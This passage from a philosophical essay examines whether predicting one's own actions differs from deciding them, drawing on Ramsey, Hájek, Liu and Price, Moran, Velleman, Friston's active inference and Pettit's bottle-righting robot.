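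According to Price, the physics of footprints and other records doesn't by itself explain why agents can affect the future but not the past, because it provides evidence in both directions. So he thinks it matters that agents deliberate before they act. To separate the direction of deliberation from the direction in which disorder increases, he imagines agents who intervene in a virtual world where disorder increases in the opposite direction to their own. They could then affect what would count as the past according to that world's thermodynamics.

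Ismael prefers to explain the agent's direction in time rather than assume it. Any physical system that gathers and uses information gives off heat, as the learner described by Shrapnel and colleagues does, so its internal direction will line up with the thermodynamic one. Deliberation also evolved to exploit records, which exist partly because of the thermodynamic gradient. In her view, the two directions are connected by physics, not by what we mean by "future". She nevertheless came to see a point in Price's thought experiment, because it discourages people from reading their own direction into the world and leaves room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence runs both ways.

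Price agrees that the directions don't line up by accident, so the two explanations are largely compatible. Ismael's explains why all the agents we meet face the same way in time, and Price's explains why facing that way makes earlier events useless as goals. But Price's explanation doesn't seem to need deliberation in particular. A machine that gave people cravings at random would break the connection between the cravings and their childhoods just as thoroughly, provided it acted before the cravings began.

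### Whether intervening is enough for agency

Intervening can occur without choosing, and vice versa, as a medical example shows. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% for severely ill patients and from 80% to 90% for mildly ill ones, and there are equal numbers of each. In a trial, a computer assigns the drug at random. About 65% of the treated patients recover, compared with 50% of the others, so the trial correctly shows that the drug helps.

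The computer's assignments are interventions in Woodward's sense because they don't depend on how ill anyone is. But the computer doesn't assign the drug to help anyone recover, and it would make the same assignments if the drug were poison.

Suppose there is only enough of the drug for half the patients, and a doctor gives it to the severely ill because it helps them most. In her records, 40% of the treated patients recover and 80% of the untreated ones do. Someone who saw only these totals might think the drug was harmful. The doctor decides whom to treat by observing how ill they are. Since that also affects whether they recover, her choices fail Woodward's last condition, even though she is plainly an agent.

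The stranger could correct the mistake if he also knew how ill each patient was and how similar patients did without the drug. The doctor already knows how ill they are. Once she has accounted for that, her decision to treat a patient gives her no further evidence about his condition, just as opening a box would add nothing to a model that already included the prize's location. She can therefore treat her own action as an intervention when she predicts its effects. The computer's assignments need no such correction, but the computer makes them without predicting their effects.

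## Deciding compared with predicting what one will do

A doctor who decides to treat a patient learns nothing about his illness from her own decision, although a stranger reading her records would. Ramsey held more generally in 1929 that a present choice of ours is, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although other people, or we ourselves later, can treat it as a sign of the past. If Ben goes to a party, the host may conclude that he takes after his sociable father, but while Ben is deciding whether to go, he considers only what would follow from going.

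Ramsey added, in a passage that Price quotes, that one's present action is in a sense "the only ultimate contingency". Ben can reason from going to its consequences, such as a late night and a slow Sunday, but he doesn't trace his going back to anything earlier. The core of what philosophers call the agent's viewpoint is that, to someone deliberating, several options seem open and which of them comes about seems to depend on their own choice. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* compares explanations of this appearance without presuming that it is accurate.

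### What a decision makes irrelevant

Ismael represents the deliberator's situation with a causal diagram. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

earlier history → decision → action ← mood, hunger, strength of will

Suppose Ben's history gives him a 30% chance of deciding to go. If he decides to go, there is a 90% chance that he turns up. If he decides to stay at home, there is still a 10% chance, because friends may drag him along. The overall chance that he turns up is

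0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Once Ben has decided to go, the chance that he goes is 0.9 whatever his history. The decision screens off his history, but not the factors on the right of the diagram. If he has a cold on Saturday, for example, 0.9 may be too high. Ismael also warns that people decide to leave a lover and then never do. So Ben can still ask, after deciding, how likely he is to carry out his decision.

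Ismael concludes that someone trying to predict her own choice has "nothing to do but simply decide". The diagram alone does not support this, because it could also be used by the host, who relies on Ben's history until she hears what he has decided and can then ignore it. Ismael's other reason is that "I decide to go" makes itself true at the moment of decision. But Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, describe a coin with a sentence on each face saying that the coin has landed that way up. The sentence that shows after a toss is always true, yet someone who knows the coin is biased can still predict which it will be. So if deciding is different, it must be for some reason other than that the answer makes itself true.

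### Betting on one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that deliberating does exclude predicting. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek attacks this view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and renames it the DARC thesis ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"). A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. According to the thesis, while Ben is deliberating about whether to go, he cannot rationally have any credence that he will, even 0.5. The host can have one, and so could Ben before he began to deliberate.

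One argument for the thesis starts from Ramsey's proposal to measure credences by bets. If someone would pay up to 5 for a bet that pays 10 if a coin lands heads, her credence in heads is 0.5. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, she should also pay up to 50 for a bet that pays 100 on heads.

Suppose Ben is choosing between coffee and tea and prefers coffee by 3 units. Someone offers him a free bet that pays 10 if he takes tea. Tea is now better than coffee by 7 units, so he accepts the bet and drinks the tea, even if he was almost certain a minute ago that he would have coffee. If the bet weren't free, he would pay up to 7 for it, which is a rate of 0.7. He would pay up to 97 for a bet that pays 100, a rate of 0.97, and nothing for one that pays 2. These rates can't all be his credence that he will take tea. They depend on the size of the prize and how much he prefers coffee, and they would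 be the same whatever he had expected to drink.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person's credence in something is the rate at which she would bet on it.
2. What she would pay for a bet on an act she is now choosing depends only on whether the winnings would make the act worth doing.
3. So no betting rate expresses how likely she thinks she is to do it.
4. So she has no credence that she will do it.

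Liu and Price show that the second step holds within Ramsey's model, where a bet on taking an option becomes an extra reward for taking it. The first step is the weak one. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that betting rates stop measuring credences when the offer of a bet affects the probability of the event, but that the credences may still exist. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake, but nobody would infer that he had no view about his sleep before the offer. James Joyce, a decision theorist, similarly says that credences about one's own acts are difficult to measure but not therefore incoherent.

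These replies seem right. Hájek adds that the argument has no premise about deliberation, so it would also rule out credences about what one will drink next week, and defenders of the thesis allow those.

Spohn also argued that a decision-maker has no use for such credences. Ben compares how good going and staying would be, and he picks the better option however likely he was to pick it. But people have many beliefs they don't use in a given decision. For example, someone choosing a wine may have a view about tomorrow's weather.

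### Certainty and evidence

Levi's main argument is about what a rational person would have to believe about herself. Suppose a diner can order red wine, white wine or a shot of petrol, and that the rules of rational choice exclude the petrol. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If she has credences about what she will order, she must be certain that she will choose rationally.
2. So she must be certain that she won't order the petrol.
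3. An option is available to her only if, for all she believes, she might choose it.
4. So the petrol isn't available, and neither is anything else that the rules exclude.
5. The rules then never exclude an available option, which leaves them with no work to do.
6. But they do sometimes exclude one, so she cannot have credences about what she will order.

Hájek objects to several of these steps. A rational person may have some doubt about her own rationality, and her evidence may even require it. She may also be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, since people often deliberate to find that out. And she is able to order the petrol even if she is certain that she won't. This last reply is the most important, because rules of choice are supposed to guide people among the things they are able to do. It is hard to evaluate an act one is certain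 not to perform, as the five-and-ten problem showed, but that difficulty arises only at a credence of exactly zero, so it gives Ben no reason to avoid a credence of 0.34.

Price once argued from evidence instead. He held that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about how she will choose, so if credences should reflect evidence, she should have no credence about her choice. Hájek finds it implausible that she has no such evidence. Ben knows his record at least as well as the host does, and he can also notice himself leaning towards staying at home. Price later put the point in terms of authority, saying that the agent's decision overrides any prediction of it. Hájek replies that this gives the onlookers a reason to withhold their credences, since they are the ones who lack the decisive information.

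Hájek also thinks the thesis would create gaps in people's credences far beyond their own choices. His example is a man deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will worry. In another of his cases, someone works out how likely a certain person is to choose each option and then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if this discovery made his credences vanish.

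Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are common. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, but she has no new figure yet. If she thinks that a guilty butler would strike again, her view on whether he will strike again is also unsettled.

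This makes the gaps look less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberation requires them. Miss Marple has a gap only because she takes time to think, and a faster detective would have a shorter one. Liu and Price also grant that one could describe her as keeping the old figure of 75%, marked "under review". To show that deciding is special, they need a reason that doesn't depend on how quickly anyone thinks.

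### The version that survives

They find the reason in Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Ben whether he believed yesterday that it would rain, he tries to remember what he thought. If someone asks whether he believes that it is raining now, he looks out of the window rather than examining his mind. Philosophers call this feature of questions about one's own present beliefs transparency, because one looks through the question about the belief to a question about the world. Moran holds that the same is true of action. Normally, Ben answers "What am I going to do?" by considering the reasons for going and for staying.

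Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Every morning he says whether he wants toast that day and whether he expects to order it the next day, and his forecasts are always wrong. After a week, the proprietor asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. The first question calls for a decision, and while he is making it, the second seems only to repeat the first.

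The guest might have a phone that forecasts his breakfast orders from his past ones. Liu and Price accept that, while he deliberates, the phone could assign a probability to his ordering toast. They don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. Someone who counts the guest and his phone as one "extended agent" can say that the thesis is false, but Liu and Price think such a dispute would be mostly about words.

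They make the same diagnosis of Joyce's disagreement with Levi. Joyce defends having credences about one's own decisions and treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. His account resembles Brian Skyrms's model, in which deliberation is a gradual change in such credences. Suppose going to the party is worth 6 to Ben and staying at home is worth 4, and he starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The average value of the two options, weighted by his credences, is 5. Since going is worth more than that, he raises his credence in going to, say, 0.6, which brings the average to 5.2. He continues until his credence in going is close to 1, and by then he has decided.

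Joyce says that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Levi would accept both claims, but he would describe what Joyce calls the agent's credence about her own act as a partly formed intention.

"Always" may be too strong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that a person deciding what to do can properly consider his beliefs about predictions of his own acts. If the host has bought extra food because she expects Ben, that is a reason for him to go. The post makes the same claim about a person's own prior beliefs about what he will do. Liu and Price consider someone who does what he predicted in order to prove himself right. They reply that his reason is that he made the prediction, not that the act was likely. The same seems true of the host's shopping, since the food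 will go to waste if Ben stays away, however likely he was to come.

The modest claim that survives all this is that a person deciding whether to do something now answers the question by considering what to do, and that a forecast based on evidence can't answer it for her. She may still have such a forecast, on her phone or in her own head. Pippa, the academic with the job offer in Hong Kong, predicted during a tea break that she would stay in Michigan, and then went back to deliberating. According to Hájek, Price himself has suggested that a deliberator may have "muted" credences about her choice, which don't guide the decision as credences normally would. Hájek rightly calls this a retreat from the original thesis, but the modest claim is the one that matters for whether self-prediction could amount to deciding.

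### Resolutions that will probably fail

Decisions that take months to carry out are a harder test. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses an example from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking about training for a marathon. If she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but believing that she will keep going would go against the evidence. Vavova compares her with someone who would certainly keep up the training but has to win a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance of success.

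If one runner has a 30% chance of winning a lottery and another has a 30% chance of keeping up her training, a bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, even though the second runner can decide to keep training and the first can't decide to win. Vavova thinks the second runner would make a factual mistake if she treated her 30% as the first treats his, because she would regard something that is up to her as though it were not. The mistake might also cause her to fail. Vavova grants that the runner can bet on herself as the bookmaker would, but only by treating herself as a stranger. The evidence is still useful when deciding what to do. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid making the attempt in a stressful month.

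Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner in her example is mostly forecasting future mornings, when she will be tired and will have to decide again. Ramsey allowed for such forecasts in a footnote, writing that one can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating one's future self. So the runner can reasonably predict what she will do in March while deciding whether to train today. But when she is standing at the door in her running shoes, the 30% forecast doesn't determine whether she should go out.

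### Knowing oneself as one knows a stranger

Moran distinguishes two stances that people can take towards themselves. In the theoretical stance, a person tries to find out what she believes or will do, as she might with anyone else. In the deliberative stance, she makes up her mind, and she knows what she will do because she has decided it. Either stance can give her accurate knowledge of the same fact.

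*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When a friend suggests savings or home repairs, he agrees that these would be better, but replies that he was only saying what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. Suppose he is right and loses the money. He knew himself very well, and could have known himself even better by studying his habits, but he treated his own conduct as something to speculate about when it was his to decide.

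Price's remark that severe depression can help people imagine an IGNUS illustrates something similar. He appeals to his readers' experience and cites no clinical evidence, so the remark doesn't show that depressed people are mere observers of themselves. The gambler isn't a mere observer of himself, because he can drop the theoretical stance whenever he likes and put the money in the bank, whereas an IGNUS has no other stance to take towards what its body does.

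Moran argues that nobody could take the theoretical stance towards her whole mind, but this does not rule out an IGNUS. His reason is that if a person treated every thought as mere data about herself, she would have no beliefs for the data to be about. At some point she has to judge, for example, that it is raining, and not just observe that she seems to think so. This argument requires an IGNUS only to make up its mind about what is true. It can judge for itself that its arm will probably go up without having any say in whether the arm goes up.

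The difference can also be described by the reasons a person uses rather than by stances, as Hieronymi (2026) prefers to do in *Prediction and Decision*. A father playing draughts with his daughter may think that he will lose because she is three pieces ahead, or he may decide to lose because it would please her. Either way he ends up thinking he will lose, but in the first case he considered what made losing likely, and in the second what counted in favour of it. No amount of evidence that he will lose would give him a reason to lose, though it might remind him of one he already has.

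### What self-prediction adds to deciding

If the modest version of the thesis is correct, self-prediction can't give an observer the agent's viewpoint, because an agent who is deciding has to answer the question of what she will do by some means other than prediction. Predicting may even compete with deciding. The gambler's forecast replaces a decision he could have made, and a runner who treats her 30% as final has stopped deciding whether to train.

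If Hájek is right that prediction and deliberation are compatible, Ben can have a credence of 0.34 that he will go to the party while he is still deciding whether to go. His forecast and his deliberation would still depend on different things. Learning that he has skipped more parties than he remembered should lower the forecast, but it doesn't make the party less enjoyable. Learning that an old friend will be there gives him a reason to go, and it raises the forecast only because he is likely to act on that reason.

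Skyrms's model comes closest to merging deciding with predicting, because in it a person deliberates by changing their credences about their own acts. But Ben's credence that he will go rises from 0.5 because going is worth 6 to him and staying only 4. If his credences responded only to evidence about his habits, he would be predicting his choice, as Anna does.

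## Predictions about oneself that make themselves true

The philosopher J. David Velleman went further than Skyrms and proposed that an intention is a prediction about oneself that makes itself true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston theorizes that the body moves to make the brain's predictions true. If either is right, predicting oneself might be a way of becoming an agent.

### Being sick and taking a walk

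Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) by comparing "I'm going to be sick," which is usually a prediction, with "I'm going to take a walk," which usually expresses an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that grammar doesn't separate the two, because the same sentence can express either. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting that she will fail, or she may have decided to, as a father might decide to lose at draughts.

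The difference lies in how the speaker would justify the remark. A man who is asked why he is going to be sick mentions the oysters he ate, which are evidence that he will be. If he is asked why he is going to take a walk, he says that it's a fine evening, which is a reason for walking. By Thompson's test, someone who says what he will do is expressing an intention if the question "Why?" applies in this second sense. Repeating the question can bring out a plan. For example, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the house's supply.

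A man refilling a tank with a pump doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and described it as "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, she meant that his movements are the intentional refilling of a tank partly because he understands them that way. Her phrase sounds like a description of a prediction that makes itself true, but she didn't mean that the knowledge comes first and sets his arm moving. If he is wrong about what he is doing, and not because of a mistaken belief about the pump, the mistake is in what he did, as when a shopper who means to buy onions puts leeks in his basket.

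Donald Davidson doubted that intentional action always involves such knowledge. A man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper may be making ten copies intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is legible. Some philosophers reply that he still knows he is making ten copies, because he can be making them even if the tenth fails, just as someone can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. Others say he knows only what he intends or is trying to do. Ozaltun (2016) defends the original claim that the agent knows what is actually happening.

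On Anscombe's view, an intention is not a forecast, even one that helps make itself true. An observer could make any number of forecasts about itself without having any practical knowledge. Velleman agrees with her that agents know what they are doing without first collecting evidence, but he tries to explain that knowledge in terms of prediction.

### From watching oneself to governing oneself

Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing. He can see where he is, but he can't remember why he is walking there, and so he stops to think. Velleman takes such cases to show that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire can affect how they behave. One can reconstruct his route from self-observation to self-government like this:

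1. A creature observes its own behaviour and predicts it, as it would predict the behaviour of anything else.
2. It wants to know and understand what it is doing.
3. It can satisfy this desire by doing what it already expects to do, so expecting to do something gives it a motive for doing it.
4. It notices that its expectations have this effect. It can now adopt any of several expectations about its next act and be right.
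5. It adopts the one that makes most sense in light of its other wants and habits, and this moves it to act.

Anna could take the first step without caring how things turn out. The motive enters at the second step, and everything later depends on it. Suppose Ben is standing in his hall on Saturday evening with his coat on, and he could go to a party or for a walk. His desire to know what he is doing would incline him to do whichever he expected to do. He likes company and has bought a bottle of wine, so he would find it easier to make sense of himself as going to the party. He therefore expects to go to the party, and he does.

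Velleman defined an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that a person has because she desires it to come true, and that presents itself to her as an expectation of this kind. Holton (2009) explains in *Velleman on Intention* why the definition has to mention desire. An insomniac believes that he won't fall asleep, his belief keeps him awake, and he realises that it does. Nobody would say that he intends to stay awake, though this would be much more plausible if he had the belief because he wanted to stay awake. Velleman's definition therefore implies that someone can have a belief about himself that makes itself true, and know that it does, without having an intention.

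In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), Velleman used the fourth step to explain why the future seems open to someone who is deciding. Ben will be right whether he says that he will go or that he won't, which is a case of what Ismael calls positive interference. As Holton presents the idea in *Free Will XV*, being entitled to affirm either answer is different from there being no particular way the future will turn out. Someone who confused the two would think his future was undetermined even if it wasn't.

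*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* instead favours the explanation that agents seem free partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. This uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because an IGNUS, which only watches its own body, is just as unsure what that body will do.

### Tripping, forgetting and leaping

Michael Bratman objected that Velleman's desire for self-knowledge would motivate too much. If people tend to do whatever they expect to do, then a woman who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should feel some pull towards doing so. Bratman called this the problem of promiscuity. If Anna shares the desire to know what she is doing, her gloomy forecast likewise gives her a motive to stay at home, even though it was only a forecast.

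Under Velleman's definition, these expectations aren't intentions, because a desire for them to come true didn't produce them. But the unwanted motive remains. A defender could say that someone who expects to trip expects an accident, so tripping on purpose would not fulfil her expectation. This reply works for the tripping case but less well for Anna, who expects to stay at home on purpose, as she usually does.

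Bratman also described cases in which someone seems to intend an act without expecting to do it. A man intends to post some bills on his way to work, but he knows how forgetful he is and doesn't believe that he will do it. Velleman answers that such a person intends only to try. But a man who may forget the bills may not even try, so he has no more right to expect that he will try than that he will post them. One could say instead that forming an intention makes someone more confident that he will act than he would otherwise have been, which is a much weaker link between intending and believing.

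A different worry is that Velleman lets people believe things without evidence. Before Ben makes up his mind, he may have no good evidence that he will go, and Paul Grice complained that such a view makes decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Velleman replied that Ben doesn't need the evidence beforehand. He may form the belief if he knows that, once he has it, it will be true and he will have enough evidence for it, because his having formed the belief is part of that evidence.

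In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares this to an example from William James. A climber can escape danger only by a terrible leap, and he has no evidence that he can make it. If he is confident, he will succeed, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate and fall. His belief that he will succeed would make itself true, but it is unclear whether he could adopt it for that reason, or whether he would be justified if he did.

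Holton's notes on Langton's objection include a case without the danger. A box in the corner contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it has. You would be right whether you believed it was red or blue, but it is hard to see how you could begin to believe either. A prize for believing it was blue would not obviously help. Ben has no such difficulty in his hall, apparently because he can make "I'm going to the party" true by walking there. The card changes colour without you doing anything, so you have nothing to decide except what to believe.

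Some philosophers therefore hold that people may form beliefs about their own actions without prior evidence when they know how to perform those actions. Ben knows how to get to a party, but the climber has never made such a leap and doesn't know whether he can. This view explains the difference between Ben and the climber better than Velleman's condition does, but it relies on an ability to act and not just on a belief's power to make itself true.

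Langton also thinks that Velleman's account makes people wrong about themselves whenever they intend anything. When she intends to buy butter, her belief that she will buy it is supposed to move her because she aims to know what she is doing. Velleman allowed that this aim could work in the background, like the aim of not hurting oneself when moving about. He later replaced this desire with an aim that belongs to part of the person's psychology rather than to the person. But Langton points out that someone who hadn't thought about avoiding pain would probably accept, if asked, that she had been doing it, whereas Langton would deny that she put the butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing.

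People are often wrong about their own motives, so her answer doesn't refute Velleman. But it is awkward for a theory that explains action by a wish for self-understanding.

### An arm that goes where the brain predicts

Friston's theory of active inference doesn't require a desire for self-knowledge. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register. When a prediction and a sensation disagree, the brain can change the prediction, or the body can move until the sensation changes.

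Suppose the brain predicts that the elbow is bent at 30 degrees, while the nerves in the arm report 0. It combines the two figures into an estimate, giving each a weight called its precision, which reflects how reliable the brain takes it to be:

estimate = (weight of sensation × 0 + weight of prediction × 30) / (sum of the weights)

If the sensation has nine times the weight of the prediction, the estimate is 3 degrees. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the sensation, the estimate is 27. Now suppose that whenever the estimate differs from what the nerves report, the muscles pull the arm towards the estimate. One round of this gives:

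| | Muscles disconnected | Muscles connected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation has nine times the weight | estimate 3, arm stays at 0 | estimate 3, arm moves to 3 |
| Prediction has nine times the weight | estimate 27, arm stays at 0 | estimate 27, arm moves to 27 |

In the top right cell, the brain closes a gap of 30 degrees by revising its prediction by 27 and moving the arm by 3. In the bottom right cell, it revises its prediction by 3 and moves the arm by 27. So to start a movement, the brain has to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still. With the muscles disconnected, the same heavily weighted prediction produces only a false belief about where the arm is.

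If the brain replaces its original prediction of 30 with the new estimate, prediction and sensation agree and the arm stops. If it keeps predicting 30, each round brings the arm closer, and the weighting affects only how quickly it eventually gets there. The arm goes to 27 and then 29.7 when the weight is on the prediction, but to 3, 5.7 and then 8.1 when the weight is on the sensation.

The prediction of 30 is useful for moving an arm because it persists whatever signals come from the nerves, though a forecaster who did the same would be a poor one. This persistence also gives the prediction the direction of fit of a desire, at least on Michael Smith's test, in which desires tend to persist when the world fails to match them. In this example the state works as a goal, even if it can be called a prediction in active inference because of how the brain computes with it.

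Friston's general theory measures the mismatch by a quantity called free energy:

free energy = -ln P(sensations) + error in beliefs

The first term is the surprise of the sensations, which is about 0.7 for sensations with a probability of one half and 4.6 for those with a probability of one in a hundred. The error term measures how far the system's beliefs are from the best ones it could hold given those sensations, and it is never below zero. The system can reduce the error by revising its beliefs, but to reduce the surprise it has to change its sensations, usually by acting.

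### Strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) apply this to anything with a boundary, which they call a particle. They divide the world into the particle's internal states, the external states, and two kinds of boundary state, sensory and active. External states affect internal states only through the boundary. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states belong to the cell's surface, and the active states include the protein filaments beneath it that move the cell. The internal states vary with the external states, so one can describe them as encoding "beliefs", which here means only probability distributions.

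If random disturbances to a particle are negligible, as they roughly are for large objects, its actions look as if they fulfil the predictions that its internal states encode. Friston and colleagues then define a "strange" particle by adding the condition that its active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its actions affect its internal states only through its senses, so it has to infer them along with the other hidden causes of what it senses. Strange particles therefore have beliefs about their own actions, which Friston and colleagues say leads to "a notion of autonomy or agency".

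In their own example, this sounds less like agency than one might expect. An observer sees a fish searching for food, but they suggest that the fish itself believes the water happens to carry it along so that food reaches its mouth. It has beliefs about its own movements without knowing that it makes them. They add that a fish could learn to connect its internal states with the results of its actions and so become aware that it controls them. To recognise itself as the author of its acts, a creature would need a deeper model that includes beliefs about how reliable its other beliefs are.

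Before it learns this, the fish resembles an IGNUS, which also infers from its senses what its body is doing. Unlike an IGNUS, the fish keeps predicting meals, and its body reliably does what it predicts. Clara's angel also made predictions that came true, but it based them on her past habits, so it would have kept predicting walks no matter how bad they were for her. If the fish's ancestors survived by expecting food and therefore getting it, the fish's predictions serve a purpose. Its belief that the water carries it doesn't contribute to that purpose.

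A simulated agent can move its arm while knowing little about its own part in the movement. Friston and colleagues gave such an agent prior beliefs that a sequence of six places would attract its finger. Its internal states predicted the sensations this would cause, and forces on its joints removed the prediction errors, so the finger traced something like handwriting. The researchers write that the agent, in effect, "thinks" only that it has the right beliefs about outside influences. They also let it observe the same movement by sight alone, as if watching someone else. An internal state that responded to downstrokes during writing responded to them again during watching, with a slight delay, so that state alone would not reveal whether the agent was writing or watching.

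In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and colleagues grant that such a simulation is incomplete as an account of sentient behaviour, because it covers responses only over short periods. To describe planning, they give each possible course of action a score:

expected free energy = expected cost - expected information gain

Cost is how surprising the expected sensations would be, given the sensations the system prefers. Information gain is how much the system expects to learn. In another simulation, an agent viewed a face one part at a time to find out whether the face was upright, inverted or rotated. It had no preferences about the answer. Before each of eight eye movements, it chose the place where it expected to learn most, and it expected to learn less from a place it had just viewed. This agent comes much closer to thick agency than the writing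 arm, because it compares the expected results of different actions and selects one. The comparison is an additional part of the model, and a system doesn't acquire it just by having to infer what it is doing.

### Dark rooms and thermostats

In 2012, Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection that if living things act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise them, and stay there. They argued that surprise depends on the kind of creature in the room. A human being expects light, company and regular meals, so she would find it very surprising to be in a dark room getting hungrier. Some animals live in the dark and aren't surprised by it.

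The information term provides a second answer. Suppose staying in the dark has an expected penalty of 1 and teaches the creature nothing, while exploring has an expected penalty of 2 and an expected information gain of 3. Subtracting the gain from the penalty gives 1 for staying and -1 for exploring, and the creature explores because the lower score is better. This answer stops working once the creature has learned what there is to learn nearby. A well-fed creature might then stay in the dark, though that may not be an objection, since well-fed animals do sleep.

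The reply about expectations explains why creatures leave dark rooms, but only by counting their needs as expectations. A prisoner who has spent a month in a dark cell has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark too. If she still "expects" light in the theory's sense, the word doesn't mean what it does in forecasting. Friston and colleagues say that these prior expectations encode preferences. The theory can therefore describe motives as predictions, but it doesn't explain how a system that only predicted could acquire them.

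Critics also charge that the theory applies to almost anything, and so explains little about agents. Some of what Friston and colleagues say supports this. They cite a theorem that, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make that behaviour optimal. They say that a thermostat has a weak sort of sentience, and that nobody can tell whether a description in terms of beliefs really fits the inside of a system, because the inside is hidden behind its boundary. They likewise claim that strange particles look as if they have agency.

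Friston and colleagues reply that particles without active states can't show any sign of inference, so the theory makes no claims about a mind inside such a particle. Researchers can also record how a system and its surroundings change over time and test whether the required pattern of influences is there. This test would sort systems by their structure, but it wouldn't obviously separate agents from other things. A thermostat's boiler affects its sensor only through the air in the room, which seems to be the sort of indirect influence that strange particles require. Friston and colleagues treat the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, because a thermostat can represent and change only one thing, while a person has a far richer model. That is reasonable for sentience as they define it, but a spectator could also have a richer model of the world.

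### The part self-reference plays

In Velleman's account, a creature's predictions about itself can motivate it to fulfil them only if it knows that they are about itself. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded an omnibus and thought, "What a shabby pedagogue that is", before realising that he was looking into a mirror. Kapitan (2012), in *Agency and First-Person Reference*, uses the story to show that someone can think about himself without knowing that he is doing so. If Mach had predicted, before recognising himself, that the shabby man would sit down, a desire to understand his own conduct would have given him no motive to sit.

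More information about the world might not supply that knowledge. Kapitan describes David Lewis's two gods, who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien thinks that awareness of one's own actions, including mental ones such as judging, makes a thought about oneself first-personal. Kapitan doubts that her account succeeds, and he discusses the worry that weighing one's options already seems to involve thinking of them as open to oneself. But if she is right, an observer that thinks of itself as "I" is already an agent, at least in its own thinking, because this kind of self-reference depends on agency.

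Even in Velleman's account, knowing that a prediction is about oneself doesn't by itself motivate anyone to act. If Ben lost the desire to understand what he was doing, he could still know that "I'm going to the party" was about him, but by Velleman's reasoning, the thought would no longer give him a motive to go. The insomniac's belief does keep him awake, but it does so by making him anxious, whether or not he wants to be awake.

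In active inference, the body can move without any beliefs about itself as the mover. Friston and colleagues ascribe purposeful-looking behaviour, including the pursuit of preferred sensations, to any particle that random disturbances hardly affect, before they introduce strange particles, which also have beliefs about their own actions. They note that the active states of strange particles still follow the same rule, which is to fulfil the predictions. The added beliefs can change what is predicted, and this is how planning comes in. But to move to 30 degrees, the elbow needs only a persistent prediction of that angle and a working connection to the muscles. If someone cuts that connection, the arm will stay where it is, even if the brain goes on predicting the arm's position and predicting its own predictions.

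## What goal-directed control consists of

An elbow that moves to a predicted angle needs a persistent state and a working connection to the muscles, but most goal-directed systems need more. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a simple robot from Pettit's 2011 book with Christian List. Its only goal is to stand bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. It has receptors that register where the objects are and which have fallen over, and wheels, grippers and levers for reaching and lifting them.

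We can see what each part of such a robot contributes by imagining that part broken. If someone tapes over the receptors, the robot has no information about the table and can only grope for bottles at random. If someone erases the setting that makes "upright" the condition to achieve, the robot still registers that a bottle is on its side and could still work out how to lift it. But nothing in the robot favours lifting the bottle over leaving it there or knocking over the next one.

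An engineer could also leave the information and the goal alone and change how the robot selects its movements. Suppose it runs through every movement it can make in a fixed order, instead of picking a movement because it will right the bottle. Some bottles would end up standing, but the robot would be as likely to knock them down again. If she restores the selection and cuts the cable to the arm, the robot will compute the correct lift, but the bottle will stay on its side.

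Feedback, which is information about how an attempt is going, is less clearly essential. A robot that looks at the table once, plans how to lift the bottle and then acts without looking again will succeed unless the bottle rolls away. How much feedback a system needs depends on how predictable its surroundings are.

A system can select an output for its effect without comparing alternatives. The robot might simulate several lifts and choose the best, but a thermostat switches on the boiler in a cold room because an engineer knew that boilers warm rooms and wired it that way. Natural selection, rather than an engineer, shaped a bacterium's responses. Such systems exercise control in a minimal sense, but thick agency requires choosing in light of expected results, which they don't do.

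### Purpose as feedback

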